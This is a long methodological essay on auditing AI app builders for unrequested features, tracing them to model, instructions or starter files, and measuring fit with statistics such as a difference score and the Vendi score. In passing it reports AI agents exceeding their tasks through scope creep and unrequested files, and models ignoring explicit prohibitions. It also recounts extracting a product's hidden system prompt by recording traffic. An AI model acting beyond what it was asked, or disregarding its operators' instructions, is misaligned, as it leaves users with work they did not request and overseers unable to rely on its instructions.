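Both reviewers calculate a precision of 50%, but they disagree about which features belong in the software. Matching scores are therefore poor evidence that two reviewers apply the same standard. Reviewers should label the features independently and calculate kappa before discussing their differences.

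*Think Like an Engineer* (2025) reports a kappa above 0.82 among three people who judged whether features proposed by an AI system were present on real websites. Judging whether a website has a search box is easier than judging whether a request implies one, so agreement on the second question may be lower. Even on the easier question, the participants had difficulty with one proposed feature, fast processing of recorded speech, because they could not assess it directly.

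### What audits have found

*LLM-assisted web application functional requirements generation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to this method. It compares specifications, the documents that describe what software should do. The researchers used software that manages two student canteens, or "messes", at an Indian institute. The software already had a human-written specification with 25 use cases (things a user can do), 10 business rules and 4 workflows that involve several people. The researchers gave four models the same description of the problem and compared their specifications with the human-written one. The table shows how many items each model wrote and how many of them matched it.

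| Model | Use cases (25 in reference) | Business rules (10) | Workflows (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 of 17 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19 of 19 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 30 | 2 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 of 28 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 6 |

GPT-4o identified use cases with 100% precision and 68% recall, while Claude had 83% precision and 100% recall. On business rules, Claude's precision was 8% and its recall was 20%. This gap is unsurprising because many applications share actions such as registering or giving feedback, but rules about who qualifies for a refund are specific to one institution. The low business-rule scores may also partly reflect the short problem description, which might not contain enough information to work out the institute's rules. An item with no match in the reference isn't necessarily superfluous, since other analysts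 might have written a different reference.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the details inside the matching items. They scored redundant content separately from incorrect content, which they considered more serious. Claude's use cases were the most complete but lost precision through redundancy. Claude and Gemini scored about the same on incorrect content. The ranking depended partly on how heavily the researchers penalized redundancy, and with a smaller penalty Claude could have had the best F1 score of the four.

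The redundancy score excluded useful additions, such as a reminder to the canteen's caretaker about unanswered requests. This is sensible for judging a draft that a person will edit, but it makes precision look better than it would under the test of purpose. Agreement between scorers was 0.82 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure for numerical scores. However, the second pair of scorers reviewed the first pair's work, and both pairs could revise their scores after discussion, so the figure probably overstates how well independent reviewers would agree.

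In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in engineering documents and called it a "propensity to overspecify". They compared AI-written passages with an expert's specification for an unmanned vehicle that detects landmines. For the requirement on protecting people, the expert asked for a greater than 95% probability of detecting mines. The model's version called for protecting soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information against terrorism, natural disasters and disease. Topcu and colleagues say such additions are often broadly relevant but rarely correct or necessary, and are impossible to trace back to the prompt.

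The other example is less clear. When asked for a logistics requirement, the model proposed that the vehicle run for at least 96 hours without new supplies, whereas the expert had specified the share of time it must be available for use. The prompt asked for a specific minimum, so the model had to supply a figure. The 96 hours is therefore a default, though probably a bad one, unlike the protection against disease, which is an unrequested addition.

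There is less evidence from finished programs. The *RealBench* program that could only create and delete collections was supposed to be a "Chroma Auditor", a tool for checking the text and labels stored in a database. This looks like template matching, because creating and deleting are two of the four CRUD operations and auditing such a database is unusual. But auditing may have been too difficult, since none of the six models passed more than about 19% of the tests on average. *RealBench* suggests that long prompts full of technical detail hid the main goal.

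Another case in the same study shows why an audit should list behaviours instead of functions. The design called for a function that turns a folder into a formatted document. The model left it out and wrote three others, which the researchers call needless. Judging by their names, one builds the document's structure and another writes the file, so together they may do much of what the missing function was meant to do. A programmer who needed the original function would have a problem, but a user might notice no difference. *RealBench* describes these cases but does not report how often they occur, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

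Marceca and colleagues noticed that the agents in all three editors tended to write documentation files that nobody had required. They also saw similar interface templates in applications with completely different purposes. They did not count how often either happened. Their detailed prompts fixed the data fields and the server's addresses, so the agents had less room to add extras than they would with an ordinary request.

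They conclude that the tools did well on established patterns such as CRUD and authentication and worse on unusual designs. Their error counts only partly support this. The login module averaged 1.1 errors per project across the three tools, and a system for queuing background tasks 3.1. But the note manager, a plain CRUD application, averaged 4.0, more than any of the others, so a familiar pattern evidently did not guarantee that the program met its requirements.

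More recent agents still leave extra files behind. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created test or draft files that the task did not call for in up to 10.33% of runs on coding tasks, and in up to 79% on tasks that involved running or testing code. These are the highest rates observed, so typical rates would be lower. Most users would mind a stray test file much less than an unrequested login page, and many would never see it.

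### Why code length is a poor substitute

Counting lines is much quicker than an audit but less reliable, because code can be long for reasons other than unrequested extras. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined AI-written changes that solved a task but were longer than the human solution. Two AI judges found "scope creep", or work beyond the task, in 50% to 65% of them, wordy code in about 60%, and excessive defensive checks in 20% to 30%. If the judges were right, at least a third of these changes stayed within the task.

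*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, so a short program can score worse than a long one. The 15 AI agents tested built programs and then kept extending them as the specification grew. Verbosity averaged 44% in their programs and 19% in 473 human-written Python repositories. A tidy login page would hardly affect the harbour program's score, but a clumsy routine for reading the tide file would raise it, even though the office asked for that feature.

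In one direct comparison, however, the AI-written programs that passed most tests were usually shorter than the originals. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave nine models finished programs and their documentation, but not the source code, and asked them to rebuild the programs. Of the 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, 85% were shorter than the original. Their median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

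The models' programs may be shorter partly because they leave out functionality. A solution could fail a quarter of the tests and still count. The models also used Python more often than any other language, while most of the originals used Rust, Go, C or C++, which often need more lines for the same job. *ProgramBench* also doesn't show how often models add unrequested features when given an ordinary request, because the original program defines what the new one should do and leaves few gaps to fill with standard features.

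Smaller changes are not always better. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models update real Python projects over up to 20 rounds. On the problems they solved, all the models tended to change fewer lines than the human developers had, but their code did worse on a maintainability index. Chen and colleagues infer that the developers' extra lines added structure that makes later work easier. The prompt also gave the models an instruction that most users would not think to give, which was to make only necessary changes and not to "expand the scope on your own or over-develop". Their short changes are therefore little evidence of how much they would add without it.

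## Tracing each feature to its source

An audit can show that nobody asked for the login on the harbour screen, but not where it came from. It may have come from the model, the harness's instructions, the starter project or files already in the user's folder. The source matters because it determines the remedy. A builder's staff can delete a login page from a starter project in minutes, but that won't help much if the model writes one anyway.

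Tracing a feature takes four steps:

1. Inspect the project before the first prompt.
2. Compare the finished program with those starting files.
3. Run the same request on the bare model, meaning the model without the builder's instructions or starter project.
4. Restore one layer at a time and count how often the feature appears.

Comparing files shows where the code came from. The repeated runs show whether the feature would have appeared anyway.

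### Inspecting the starting files

Some starter projects include a login before an AI model has changed them. According to *Auth Overview*, in the documentation for the conventional web framework Blitz.js, every new application has sign-up, log-in and log-out, database models for users and sessions, and a folder for the login code. A reviewer who looked in that folder before the first prompt would know that the login came from the starter project.

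The documentation of AI app builders can be harder to interpret. Base44's *Managing login and registration* states that all new apps come with login pages "built in", along with pages for registering and resetting a password. But it also describes setting these up "if your app requires login", and it credits the AI with building the two password pages. So it is unclear whether the harbour office would get a login, and whether a template or the model would supply it. Base44's older login screen appears automatically and users cannot redesign it, so it may not be among the project's files. Reviewers should run the untouched project as well as read it.

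Other builders add a login only when the user asks for one or the app needs one. Replit tells users who want its login service to ask for it in their prompt. In Google AI Studio, the agent detects when an app needs a database or login and sets it up after the user approves. A record of that approval would show that the agent proposed the login, but it would be hard for a user who approved it to call it unrequested.

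If a builder creates the project only after the first prompt, the reviewer can ask for a page with a single word on it and check what else the project contains. The result only approximates the starter project, because the model may already have added or removed files.

The reviewer then compares the saved files with the finished program. A login page that is identical in both came from the starter project. One that is only in the finished program was added during the run, but the starter project may still have prompted it. For example, a model that finds an empty users table in the database may write a login page to go with it.

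Existing files can have the same effect. If the harbour office builds its tide screen in the same folder as an old berth-booking site, the model may imitate that site's login. Files can also contain instructions. According to OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex, which the website Tech Dev Notes reproduces in *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, the contents of any AGENTS.md file in the project's top folder go into the prompt. A forgotten line in that file, such as "every page requires a login", would affect the tide screen. Repeating the request in an empty folder would show whether the old files mattered.

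### Removing and restoring layers

Suppose the harbour office uses an app builder whose starter project includes a login page. The office submits its full request 20 times, and all 20 programs have a login. When the bare model is given the same request 20 times, 14 of the programs have one.

Without a harness, the bare model can only return text, so for this comparison the reviewer has to ask for the whole program in one reply or supply a minimal tool for writing files. The model version, settings and request should match the builder's, and the request should include any answers the user gave to the builder's questions.

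The reviewer then restores the builder's instructions and starter project, separately and together. These are the invented results:

| Builder's instructions | Starter project with login | Programs with a login |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 17 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 of 20 |

Removing only the starter project still leaves a login in 17 of 20 programs, so in most runs the model would have written a login page if it had not found one. The file comparison would not have shown this. It would have traced all 20 logins to the starter project, because the code did come from there.

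The number of the 20 logins attributed to each layer depends on the order in which the reviewer restores the layers. If the reviewer restores the instructions first, they add three logins and the starter project adds another three. If the reviewer restores the starter project first, it adds six and the instructions add none, because every program already has a login.

One way around this is to average each component's contribution over the possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. With the bare model's 14 logins as the baseline, the average attributes 1.5 logins to the instructions and 4.5 to the starter project. The three numbers add up to 20, but they do not predict how many logins a repair would prevent. Removing only the starter project prevents three logins, not 4.5, and removing only the instructions prevents none.

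The bare model produced 14 logins, but replacing it would not necessarily prevent that many. A different model might produce a login in only two of 20 bare runs, yet the complete builder could still deliver one every time because the starter project would supply it. The office would see an improvement only if it changed both the model and the starter project. A useful test of a repair compares the complete builder with and without the proposed change. With so few runs, the difference between 14 and 17 could easily be chance, so the evidence against the instructions is weak.

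### When one layer relies on another

An early app builder shows that layers can also work against each other. In 2023 the web framework company Wasp released a generator that turned a short description into a complete application. Wasp co-founder Martin Sosic described it as "optimized for producing CRUD business web apps" in *How we built a GPT code agent that generates full-stack web apps*.

In the generator's first stage, which Sosic called "step zero", ordinary code with no model involved wrote configuration files, basic styling and some of the login logic, based on options such as the login method. GPT-4 then planned the application's data, operations and pages, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 wrote most of the code. Sosic published the planning prompt for a to-do list app. It required a "User" entity (an entity is a kind of record the application stores) with a username and password, and its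 sample application included a dashboard that only logged-in users could open. It also included the guidance that a plan would typically have at least two entities. With a prompt like that, the harbour screen would have had user records whatever the office wrote.

The same prompt forbade the model to create login or signup pages "under any circumstances". The pages already existed, and the rule prevented duplicates. Someone who read only that line might conclude that Wasp was trying to keep logins out of its applications.

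If a tester removed Wasp's ready-made login files but left the prompt unchanged, a model that followed the prompt would produce an application with user records and no login page, even if the bare model would have written one. So removing the starter files would remove the page, unlike in the harbour example. Sosic reported that even GPT-4 sometimes did things the prompt explicitly forbade, so this prediction would need testing.

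OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex suggest another way that layers could interact. OpenAI encouraged the model to be "ambitious" and creative in a new project, but wanted it to do exactly what the user asked, with "surgical precision", in an existing codebase. An app builder with similar instructions might behave more cautiously when it begins from a starter project, because the model would already have code to work with. Deleting the starter project could then remove one login page but lead the model to add several other features.

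### Instructions that add or withhold features

Published instructions can help testers choose which layer to test first. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), which describes a research system for building web applications, includes instructions to deliver a "substantially complete" prototype and to aim for "full-scope completion". These phrases could encourage extra features, although a model might reasonably take "full scope" to mean everything in the request. The same instructions also call for identifying the user's explicit constraints and checking the result against the original request. Finding out which of these instructions have more influence would require running the system with and without each set.

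Examples in the instructions may also influence which features the model adds. To teach planning, the Codex prompt shows a good plan for a theme switch that remembers the user's preference, and its examples of poor planning include "Add dark mode toggle". If the model kept adding a dark mode to the harbour screen, a reviewer could replace those examples with unrelated ones and repeat the runs.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also suggests that developers tell the model to include text in an interface only when people need it, and to remove "filler badges" and redundant headings. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing the instructions for Claude 4, compared such prohibitions to warning signs and suggested that they often reveal what a model did before someone told it not to. The guide supports that interpretation here, because OpenAI states that its examples address behaviour it has seen in GPT-6.2.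 This is some evidence that the bare model adds needless text, but we can infer little from it about logins or edit forms. A prohibition can also have a different purpose, as Wasp's rule about login pages shows.

The guide also encourages the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working when a detail is unclear. For the short harbour request, the model might guess whether staff need accounts instead of asking.

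Claude Design, Anthropic's tool for making web pages and other designs, launched in April 2026, reportedly takes the opposite approach. Linas Valiukas, in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, describes recording the traffic between a browser and Anthropic's servers during one session and finding 30,240 characters of instructions. The instructions told the model to avoid filler, to ask the user before adding sections or pages, and to ask at least ten questions. But they ended by encouraging it to "surprise the user", so they did not push only towards restraint.

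Other copies of the prompt match parts of this account. *claude design system prompt*, which xdimtech (2026) posted two days after the launch, has the same opening. Another copy, *Claude Design System Prompt*, has the same unusual ban on a particular scrolling command. Neither copy comes from Anthropic, and the two may share a source. The evidence for the rule about asking before adding pages, which matters most for unrequested features, is Valiukas's recording of a single session.

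Valiukas attributes the quality of the results mainly to the prompt, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, is available elsewhere. The article does not report a test of the bare model on the same request. Claude Design also had 55 tools and a second copy of the model that checked the finished pages, so the prompt was not the only difference. One tool inserted ready-made parts, such as phone frames and the shell of a slide presentation. In a product like this, a file that appears after the first prompt may not be the model's own work, and a reviewer needs the record of tool calls to find out where it came from.

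### Lovable, v0 and Replit compared

A comparison of three commercial builders shows how much can remain unexplained when nobody tests the underlying model on its own. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) gave Lovable, v0 and Replit the same prompt for a nature park application that would let visitors record wildlife sightings on a map, report safety problems and subscribe to notifications about particular animals. Each tool built the application three times between 6 and 21 May 2026, with no further instructions or manual corrections. da Mota then scanned the nine projects with SonarQube, a program that checks code for likely problems.

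| Tool | Identified template or software | Lines of code per project | Duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Template tanstack_start_ts | 5,603 to 5,781 | 0% |
| v0 | Next.js 16.2.4 | 8,790 to 9,515 | At most 7% |
| Replit | Node.js 24 | 15,736 to 16,827 | About 60% on average |

Projects from the same tool were very similar, differing in length by less than 10%, while Replit's projects were nearly three times as long as Lovable's. Since the prompt never changed, the differences between tools must come from the products or from chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in length because length varied so little within each tool.

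Each product combines a model, instructions and starting files, and this design cannot separate their effects. The shared framework in the v0 projects is the easiest similarity to explain, because Vercel's *Creating a full-stack app* states that v0 "defaults to Next.js", though that default could come from a template or an instruction. Replit's duplicated lines are harder to explain. They might come from ready-made files, code that another program generated, or the model repeating itself.

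The study measured code quality and did not list features, so it does not show whether all nine projects had a login or a dashboard. The prompt would also have been a poor test of unrequested logins, because an application that notifies people about their chosen animals needs some way to identify them, so a login could be an implied feature.

Lovable's results show how hard it is to assign a cause afterwards. SonarQube reported 204 uses of outdated functions across Lovable's three projects, more than half of all the problems it found there. Da Mota's explanation is that models learn from old code and reproduce functions that developers have since abandoned. That is plausible, but some of the outdated code could have come from the template.

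The simplest template explanation, that an unchanging template supplied all 204, can't be right unless the model deleted some. Each project would have had 68, but one had only 59 problems of any kind. The other two had 164 and 167.

However, the Lovable projects came from two versions of the template, dated 6 May and 12 May, so at least one project started from different files. The study attributes the unusual project to the model's randomness, but it does not report which project used which version, so a difference between the versions could also be the cause. Scanning both untouched templates with SonarQube would show how many of the outdated functions were there from the start.

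The model may have varied as well. The study used free accounts, and it suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the platforms switch to weaker models at busy times. A reviewer should therefore record the model and template version for every run, if the builder discloses them, and complete the runs close together in time.

All the websites in *One Tool, One Taste?* were built with Lovable, so the study cannot separate the model's influence from the platform's either. The similarity between the sites may also come from the preferences of the students who built them, or from the three-hour class on vibe coding they attended beforehand. The researchers call for controlled comparisons across tools and models. These would need to test several models with the same set of starter projects.

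Lovable's update nearly provided part of such an experiment. Lovable's *Upgrade a project to TanStack Start* states that the new template became the default for most new projects on 13 May, in the middle of the nature-park study. Anyone who had submitted the same request repeatedly before and after that date could have compared the features, if the model and instructions had stayed the same. The comparison would probably have revealed more about page structure than about logins, because Lovable replaced the framework and changed how pages reach the browser but kept Supabase, an outside service, for databases and logins (Hedin, 2026, *Building apps using TanStack Start*).

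## Measuring whether features depend on the request

Tracing may show that the model wrote the login page on the harbour screen, but the model might have written the same page for any request. To find out, a tester has to change the request and see whether the feature appears when users need it and disappears when they don't. The tester has to run each of several requests many times.

### Why one program proves little

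In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had AI agents build an online board for teams to review how their work went, 90 times from the same detailed specification. Seven of the runs used Claude Opus 4.6 with identical settings. Their source code ranged from 792 to 1,319 lines, and their CSS, which controls a page's appearance, from 41 to 626. All seven applications scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 for how well they worked. Mehta advises treating any single output as "one sample from a wide distribution".

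The newer Opus 4.7 was more consistent, writing 273 to 395 lines of CSS in six identical runs. The specification listed the required features, so the study does not show how much unrequested features vary from run to run.

Testers cannot simply switch the randomness off. Many models have a temperature setting, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. But when *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same model at temperature zero, 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. Some current models, including Opus 4.7, do not let users change the temperature.

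Repeating one request shows how often the feature appears, but not why. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that coding models often settle on one wrong reading of a vague task and repeat it every time. One exercise was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number. Such consistent errors affected over 10% of the tasks in the MBPP benchmark, and over 50% when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer.

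If all 20 harbour screens include a login, the model may add a login to everything, or it may have taken "noticeboard" in the request to mean a place where staff post messages, which would need accounts. Requesting other programs that don't need a login would distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the same request would not.

### The score D

The test has four steps:

1. Choose one feature, such as a login, and decide what counts as having it.
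2. Write several requests that need the feature and several that do not, all for the same kind of software.
3. Run each request many times, starting from a clean project each time.
4. Compare how often the feature appears in the two groups.

For the harbour office, the requests that need accounts might include a page where skippers see their own berth bookings and one where boat owners pay their own bills. The tide screen, a ferry timetable and a calculator for mooring fees would not need accounts. The requests should describe the need without naming the feature. "Each skipper sees only their own bookings" tests whether the system can work out that accounts are necessary, whereas "add a login" mostly tests whether it responds to the word "login". Reviewers should decide what each request needs before they see any programs, and they can use the same test of purpose that they use to label features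 in an audit.

The score is the difference between the two rates:

D = rate when needed − rate when not needed

The simplest version uses two requests. In the invented results for the harbour office, the bare model put a login in 14 of 20 tide screens. Suppose it also puts one in 19 of 20 berth-booking pages. Then

D = 19/20 − 14/20 = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25

A system scores 1 if it adds a login every time one is needed and never otherwise. It scores 0 if it adds a login equally often whether or not one is needed, which is template matching as defined earlier. A negative score means the login appears more often when it isn't needed. Doctors use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge a diagnostic test by comparing how often it is positive in sick people and in healthy people.

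D is best reported with both rates. A builder that added a login to a quarter of the programs that needed one, and to none of the others, would also score 0.25, but its fault would be leaving out needed logins. Luo and colleagues' measure for defensive code, which divides one rate by the other, would give that builder a perfect score because the builder never adds an unneeded login. The same measure gives the harbour example 26%.

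In 22 runs in Mehta's study, the agent's instructions included a long prompt that called for a premium, modern look. All 22 results scored at least 4 out of 5 for visual quality, while all 45 runs without a design prompt scored exactly 3. If a score of 4 or more counts as the feature, D is 1, the largest possible difference. An AI model assigned the scores from screenshots, and a person checked them.

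That prompt explicitly asked for visual quality, so the result is clear evidence that agents respond to what they are told, but we can learn little from it about needs that a system has to infer. The prompts also had a side effect. Agents using Opus 4.7 produced marketing-style landing pages with invented product names when given either the long prompt or a one-paragraph version, although neither mentioned a landing page.

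### How many runs are enough

The harbour result of 19 against 14 could be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, measures how surprising the result would be if the request made no difference. Seven of the 40 programs had no login, and only one of those seven was a berth-booking page. If the seven had been scattered at random, the probability that at most one would land among the 20 berth-booking pages is 4.6%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction, gives

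p = 2 × [C(20,0) × C(20,7) + C(20,1) × C(20,6)] / C(40,7) ≈ 0.09

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so 20 runs of each request are too few here. Mehta got the same p-value when comparing how often a drag-and-drop feature failed on the first try, in 11 of 40 runs with a design prompt and 5 of 45 without, and called the pattern "descriptive rather than definitive".

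A p-value of 0.09 does not show that D is zero. A common method gives a 95% interval for D of about 0.01 to 0.47, which just excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05, because Fisher's test is more conservative. The data are therefore consistent with the request having almost no influence or a moderate one. They rule out perfect adherence to the request, which would have put no logins on the tide screens.

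If the true rates were 95% and 70%, a test with 20 runs of each request would reach significance only about 45% of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take a little over 40 runs of each. Larger differences need far fewer runs. If a login appeared in all five runs of one request and in none of five runs of the other, the p-value would be 0.008.

Even a unanimous result leaves room for exceptions. Richter and Papadakis give a formula for the number of identical results, k, needed to conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the chance of a different result is at most ε:

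k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up

A tester needs 29 runs, all with a login, to be 95% confident that at most 10% of runs would lack one. The harbour office's complete builder produced a login in all 20 of its runs, so at the same confidence level, up to 14% of runs could lack one.

These calculations treat each run as independent. That is reasonable when comparing two particular requests, but not when drawing conclusions about requests in general, because runs of the same request tend to agree. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by

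1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is how strongly runs of the same request resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If four requests are run five times each and ρ is 0.5, the 20 runs carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Twenty different requests run once each would carry the full 20. For a claim about what a builder generally does, it is therefore usually better to add requests than to repeat the same ones.

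A tester also needs to decide when to stop adding runs. Stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for a fluke. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search engines, recommends varying the wording and the date, and repeating a measurement until its interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. The harbour office could decide in advance to continue until it knows D to within ±0.15.

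Some app builders ask questions before they finish, and the answers can change the result. *From Prompt to Product* (2025) tested Bolt and other app builders, choosing at random when Bolt offered two options. In a test of logins, a random answer to "Do you want user accounts?" could contradict the request. It would be better to write answers in advance to match each request, and to count separately the runs in which the builder asked a question.

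### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

D follows one feature at a time. To measure how much whole outputs differ, researchers often use the Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of items. These go into a square table, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself, and every entry is divided by the number of items, n. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, then add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation is distributed. A few large eigenvalues mean that most items resemble one another. The score is

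Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The measure ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they are completely different (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

Take the harbour program with ten features and a second version that lacks only the login. They share nine of the ten features, so their similarity could be set at 0.9. The eigenvalues are (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 and (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05, which gives

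Vendi = exp(−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 1.22

So the two programs count as about 1.22 different programs out of 2. Ten programs in which every pair had a similarity of 0.9 would score 1.65 out of 10.

Triaridis and colleagues applied the score to the sets of ten pages in their webpage experiment. To measure structure, they removed the content from each page's code and compared embeddings of what remained. To measure appearance, they compared embeddings of screenshots. The table compares the average scores of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. WebSight is the simple, synthetic collection of pages that supplied design attributes, and Design2Code is the more realistic one.

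| Model and method | Structure (out of 10) | Appearance (out of 10) | Share of pages judged unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, request only | 2.16 | 2.45 | – |
| GPT-5.5 with WebSight attributes | 3.96 | 4.12 | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with Design2Code attributes | 3.27 | 3.46 | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, request only | 2.43 | 3.15 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 with WebSight attributes | 3.84 | 4.08 | 75.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 with Design2Code attributes | 3.27 | 3.24 | 80.7% |

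The last column comes from a separate check, in which an AI judge started with a mix of ten pages generated from the request alone and ten generated with added attributes. It repeatedly removed the page least like the others until ten were left. If the two methods had produced equally varied pages, about half of the removed pages would have come from each.

The two measures do not always agree. With Design2Code attributes, Kimi's Vendi score for appearance rose only from 3.15 to 3.24, yet the judge found those pages much more unusual than the request-only ones. For both models, WebSight produced higher Vendi scores than Design2Code but a lower share of unusual pages. A small difference in Vendi scores is therefore weak evidence that one system is more varied than another.

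The score also depends on what the similarity measure captures. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared embeddings with people's judgements of how similar written answers were. Embeddings of whole answers captured content only partly and form "hardly at all". Software could have the same problem, since a small login link in the corner of a page would hardly change a screenshot. For unrequested features, a similarity score calculated from the feature lists that reviewers make in an audit would be safer.

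Counting distinct programs is no better, because different programs can share the same underlying structure. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a model repeatedly modified a program over 300 steps. With one prompt, it produced an average of 52 distinct programs but only 1.7 distinct underlying structures. The researchers had chosen that prompt because it produced few structures in an earlier round, but the number stayed low across 30 new sequences. Another prompt produced 140 structures.

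### Why variety is not the same as fit

A builder could add a login to half of its programs at random, so that its output varied a great deal but the request had no influence on which programs got a login. The next table compares that builder with two others, using equal numbers of requests that do and don't need a login. The Vendi scores compare programs only by whether they have a login, so a score of 1 means that all or none of them have one, and 2 means that half do.

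| Builder | Login when needed | Login when not needed | D | Vendi for one request | Vendi for all requests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds a login | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows the request | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The builder that follows the request has no variety within a single request, which is what the harbour office wants. A low score on repeated runs of one request is therefore not by itself a sign of template matching, and this limits what the webpage experiment can show. Comparing variety within and between requests separates the random builder from the one that follows the request. However, a builder that did the opposite of what was needed would get the same two Vendi scores as the good one, and only D would distinguish them.

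Asking for variety can make results worse. Triaridis and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra design 20 working folding chairs in 3D. Telling it to make each chair different from the last increased variety but lowered the average quality rating from 82 to 71. With attributes drawn from real chairs, variety increased further and the rating was 84. Variety does not have to reduce quality, but asking only for difference gave the model no guidance on which differences would work.

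In the webpage experiment, Kimi's request-only pages were more varied than GPT-5.5's, but Kimi was the model that kept using JavaScript after the researchers told it not to. It stopped only when they emphasised the instruction.

*Design Theater* measured how similar the pages looked separately from how well they fit the task. Each of its 24 tasks implied two design principles, such as preventing errors, without naming them. The two tools whose pages looked least alike, on average, were ChatGPT and Firebase Studio. ChatGPT implemented 35 of the 48 principles, the most of any tool, and Firebase Studio implemented 14, the fewest. Differences in how their pages looked therefore did not show which tool had met the users' needs.

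*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) compared lists of user stories, which are short statements, written during planning, of what a user wants from the software. Students' lists scored 98.6% for diversity, and repeated lists from Claude 3 Sonnet scored 44.2%. Some of the gap is unsurprising because the students were different people, while the model's lists all came from one system. The paper also notes that a model that writes diverse but irrelevant stories isn't necessarily useful.

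### Tool choices in Claude Code

Some of the best data on repeated choices comes from Amplifying, a research firm that studies which services and code libraries coding agents select. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) wrote 100 prompts, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", in 20 categories. No prompt named a tool. They ran the relevant prompts in four small projects, three times with each of three Claude models, and restored the project after every prompt. This produced 2,430 responses in February 2026, and 2,073 of them had an identifiable main choice.

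In July, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reported 810 responses by Claude Fable 5 to the same prompts, with 761 identifiable choices. Two choices were nearly fixed. For payments, the agent chose Stripe in 64 of 70 cases in the first study and 21 of 21 in the second. For automated testing and release, it chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 cases and then 55 of 55.

A choice that rarely varies may simply be a good one. The prompts did not include projects that had a reason to avoid Stripe, such as a shop in a country where it is unavailable. The rate at which Stripe is chosen when it is unsuitable is therefore unknown, and D cannot be calculated without it. Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

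Other choices changed between models. Custom code, where the agent wrote a feature instead of using an outside tool, rose from 11% of choices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. For caching, which stores results for quick reuse, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote custom code, while Fable 5 did in 57% of cases. In one response, Fable 5 explained that a simple in-memory cache was enough because the project had no database or caching service and ran as a single process. This explanation refers to the specific project, which is some evidence against template matching.

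Amplifying attributes the rise to the newer generation of models, because the two models with the latest training data gave nearly the same result. But it tested both models months after the older three, so changes to Claude Code in the meantime could also have contributed. The labels are also imperfect. Ong and Vikati checked 50 responses labelled as custom code, and about 80% were clear cases.

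With Fable 5, the most common choice changed with the project in 13 of the 20 categories. Some of these changes were unavoidable. The agent tested JavaScript projects with Vitest and the Python project with pytest, and neither tool works for the other language. The choice of ready-made interface parts is a better example. The agent chose shadcn/ui in all 11 identifiable cases in a Next.js project and Mantine in all 10 in a plain React project, although both libraries work with React. The rate for shadcn/ui therefore differs by 1 between the two projects, the largest possible difference.

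This shows that the project influenced the choice, but not which aspect of the project did, because there was only one project of each type. The 21 responses came from repeated runs of a few prompts, and more runs would not show which aspect mattered. In some other categories, the changes could be due to chance. For example, the leading choice for live updates in the React project accounted for only 27% of at most 15 responses.

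The choice also depends on the agent. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared 1,452 choices by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The two agents had the same most common choice in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. For text messages and notifications, Claude Code chose the service Twilio 59% of the time. Codex chose Twilio 25% of the time and chose custom code slightly more often than Twilio.

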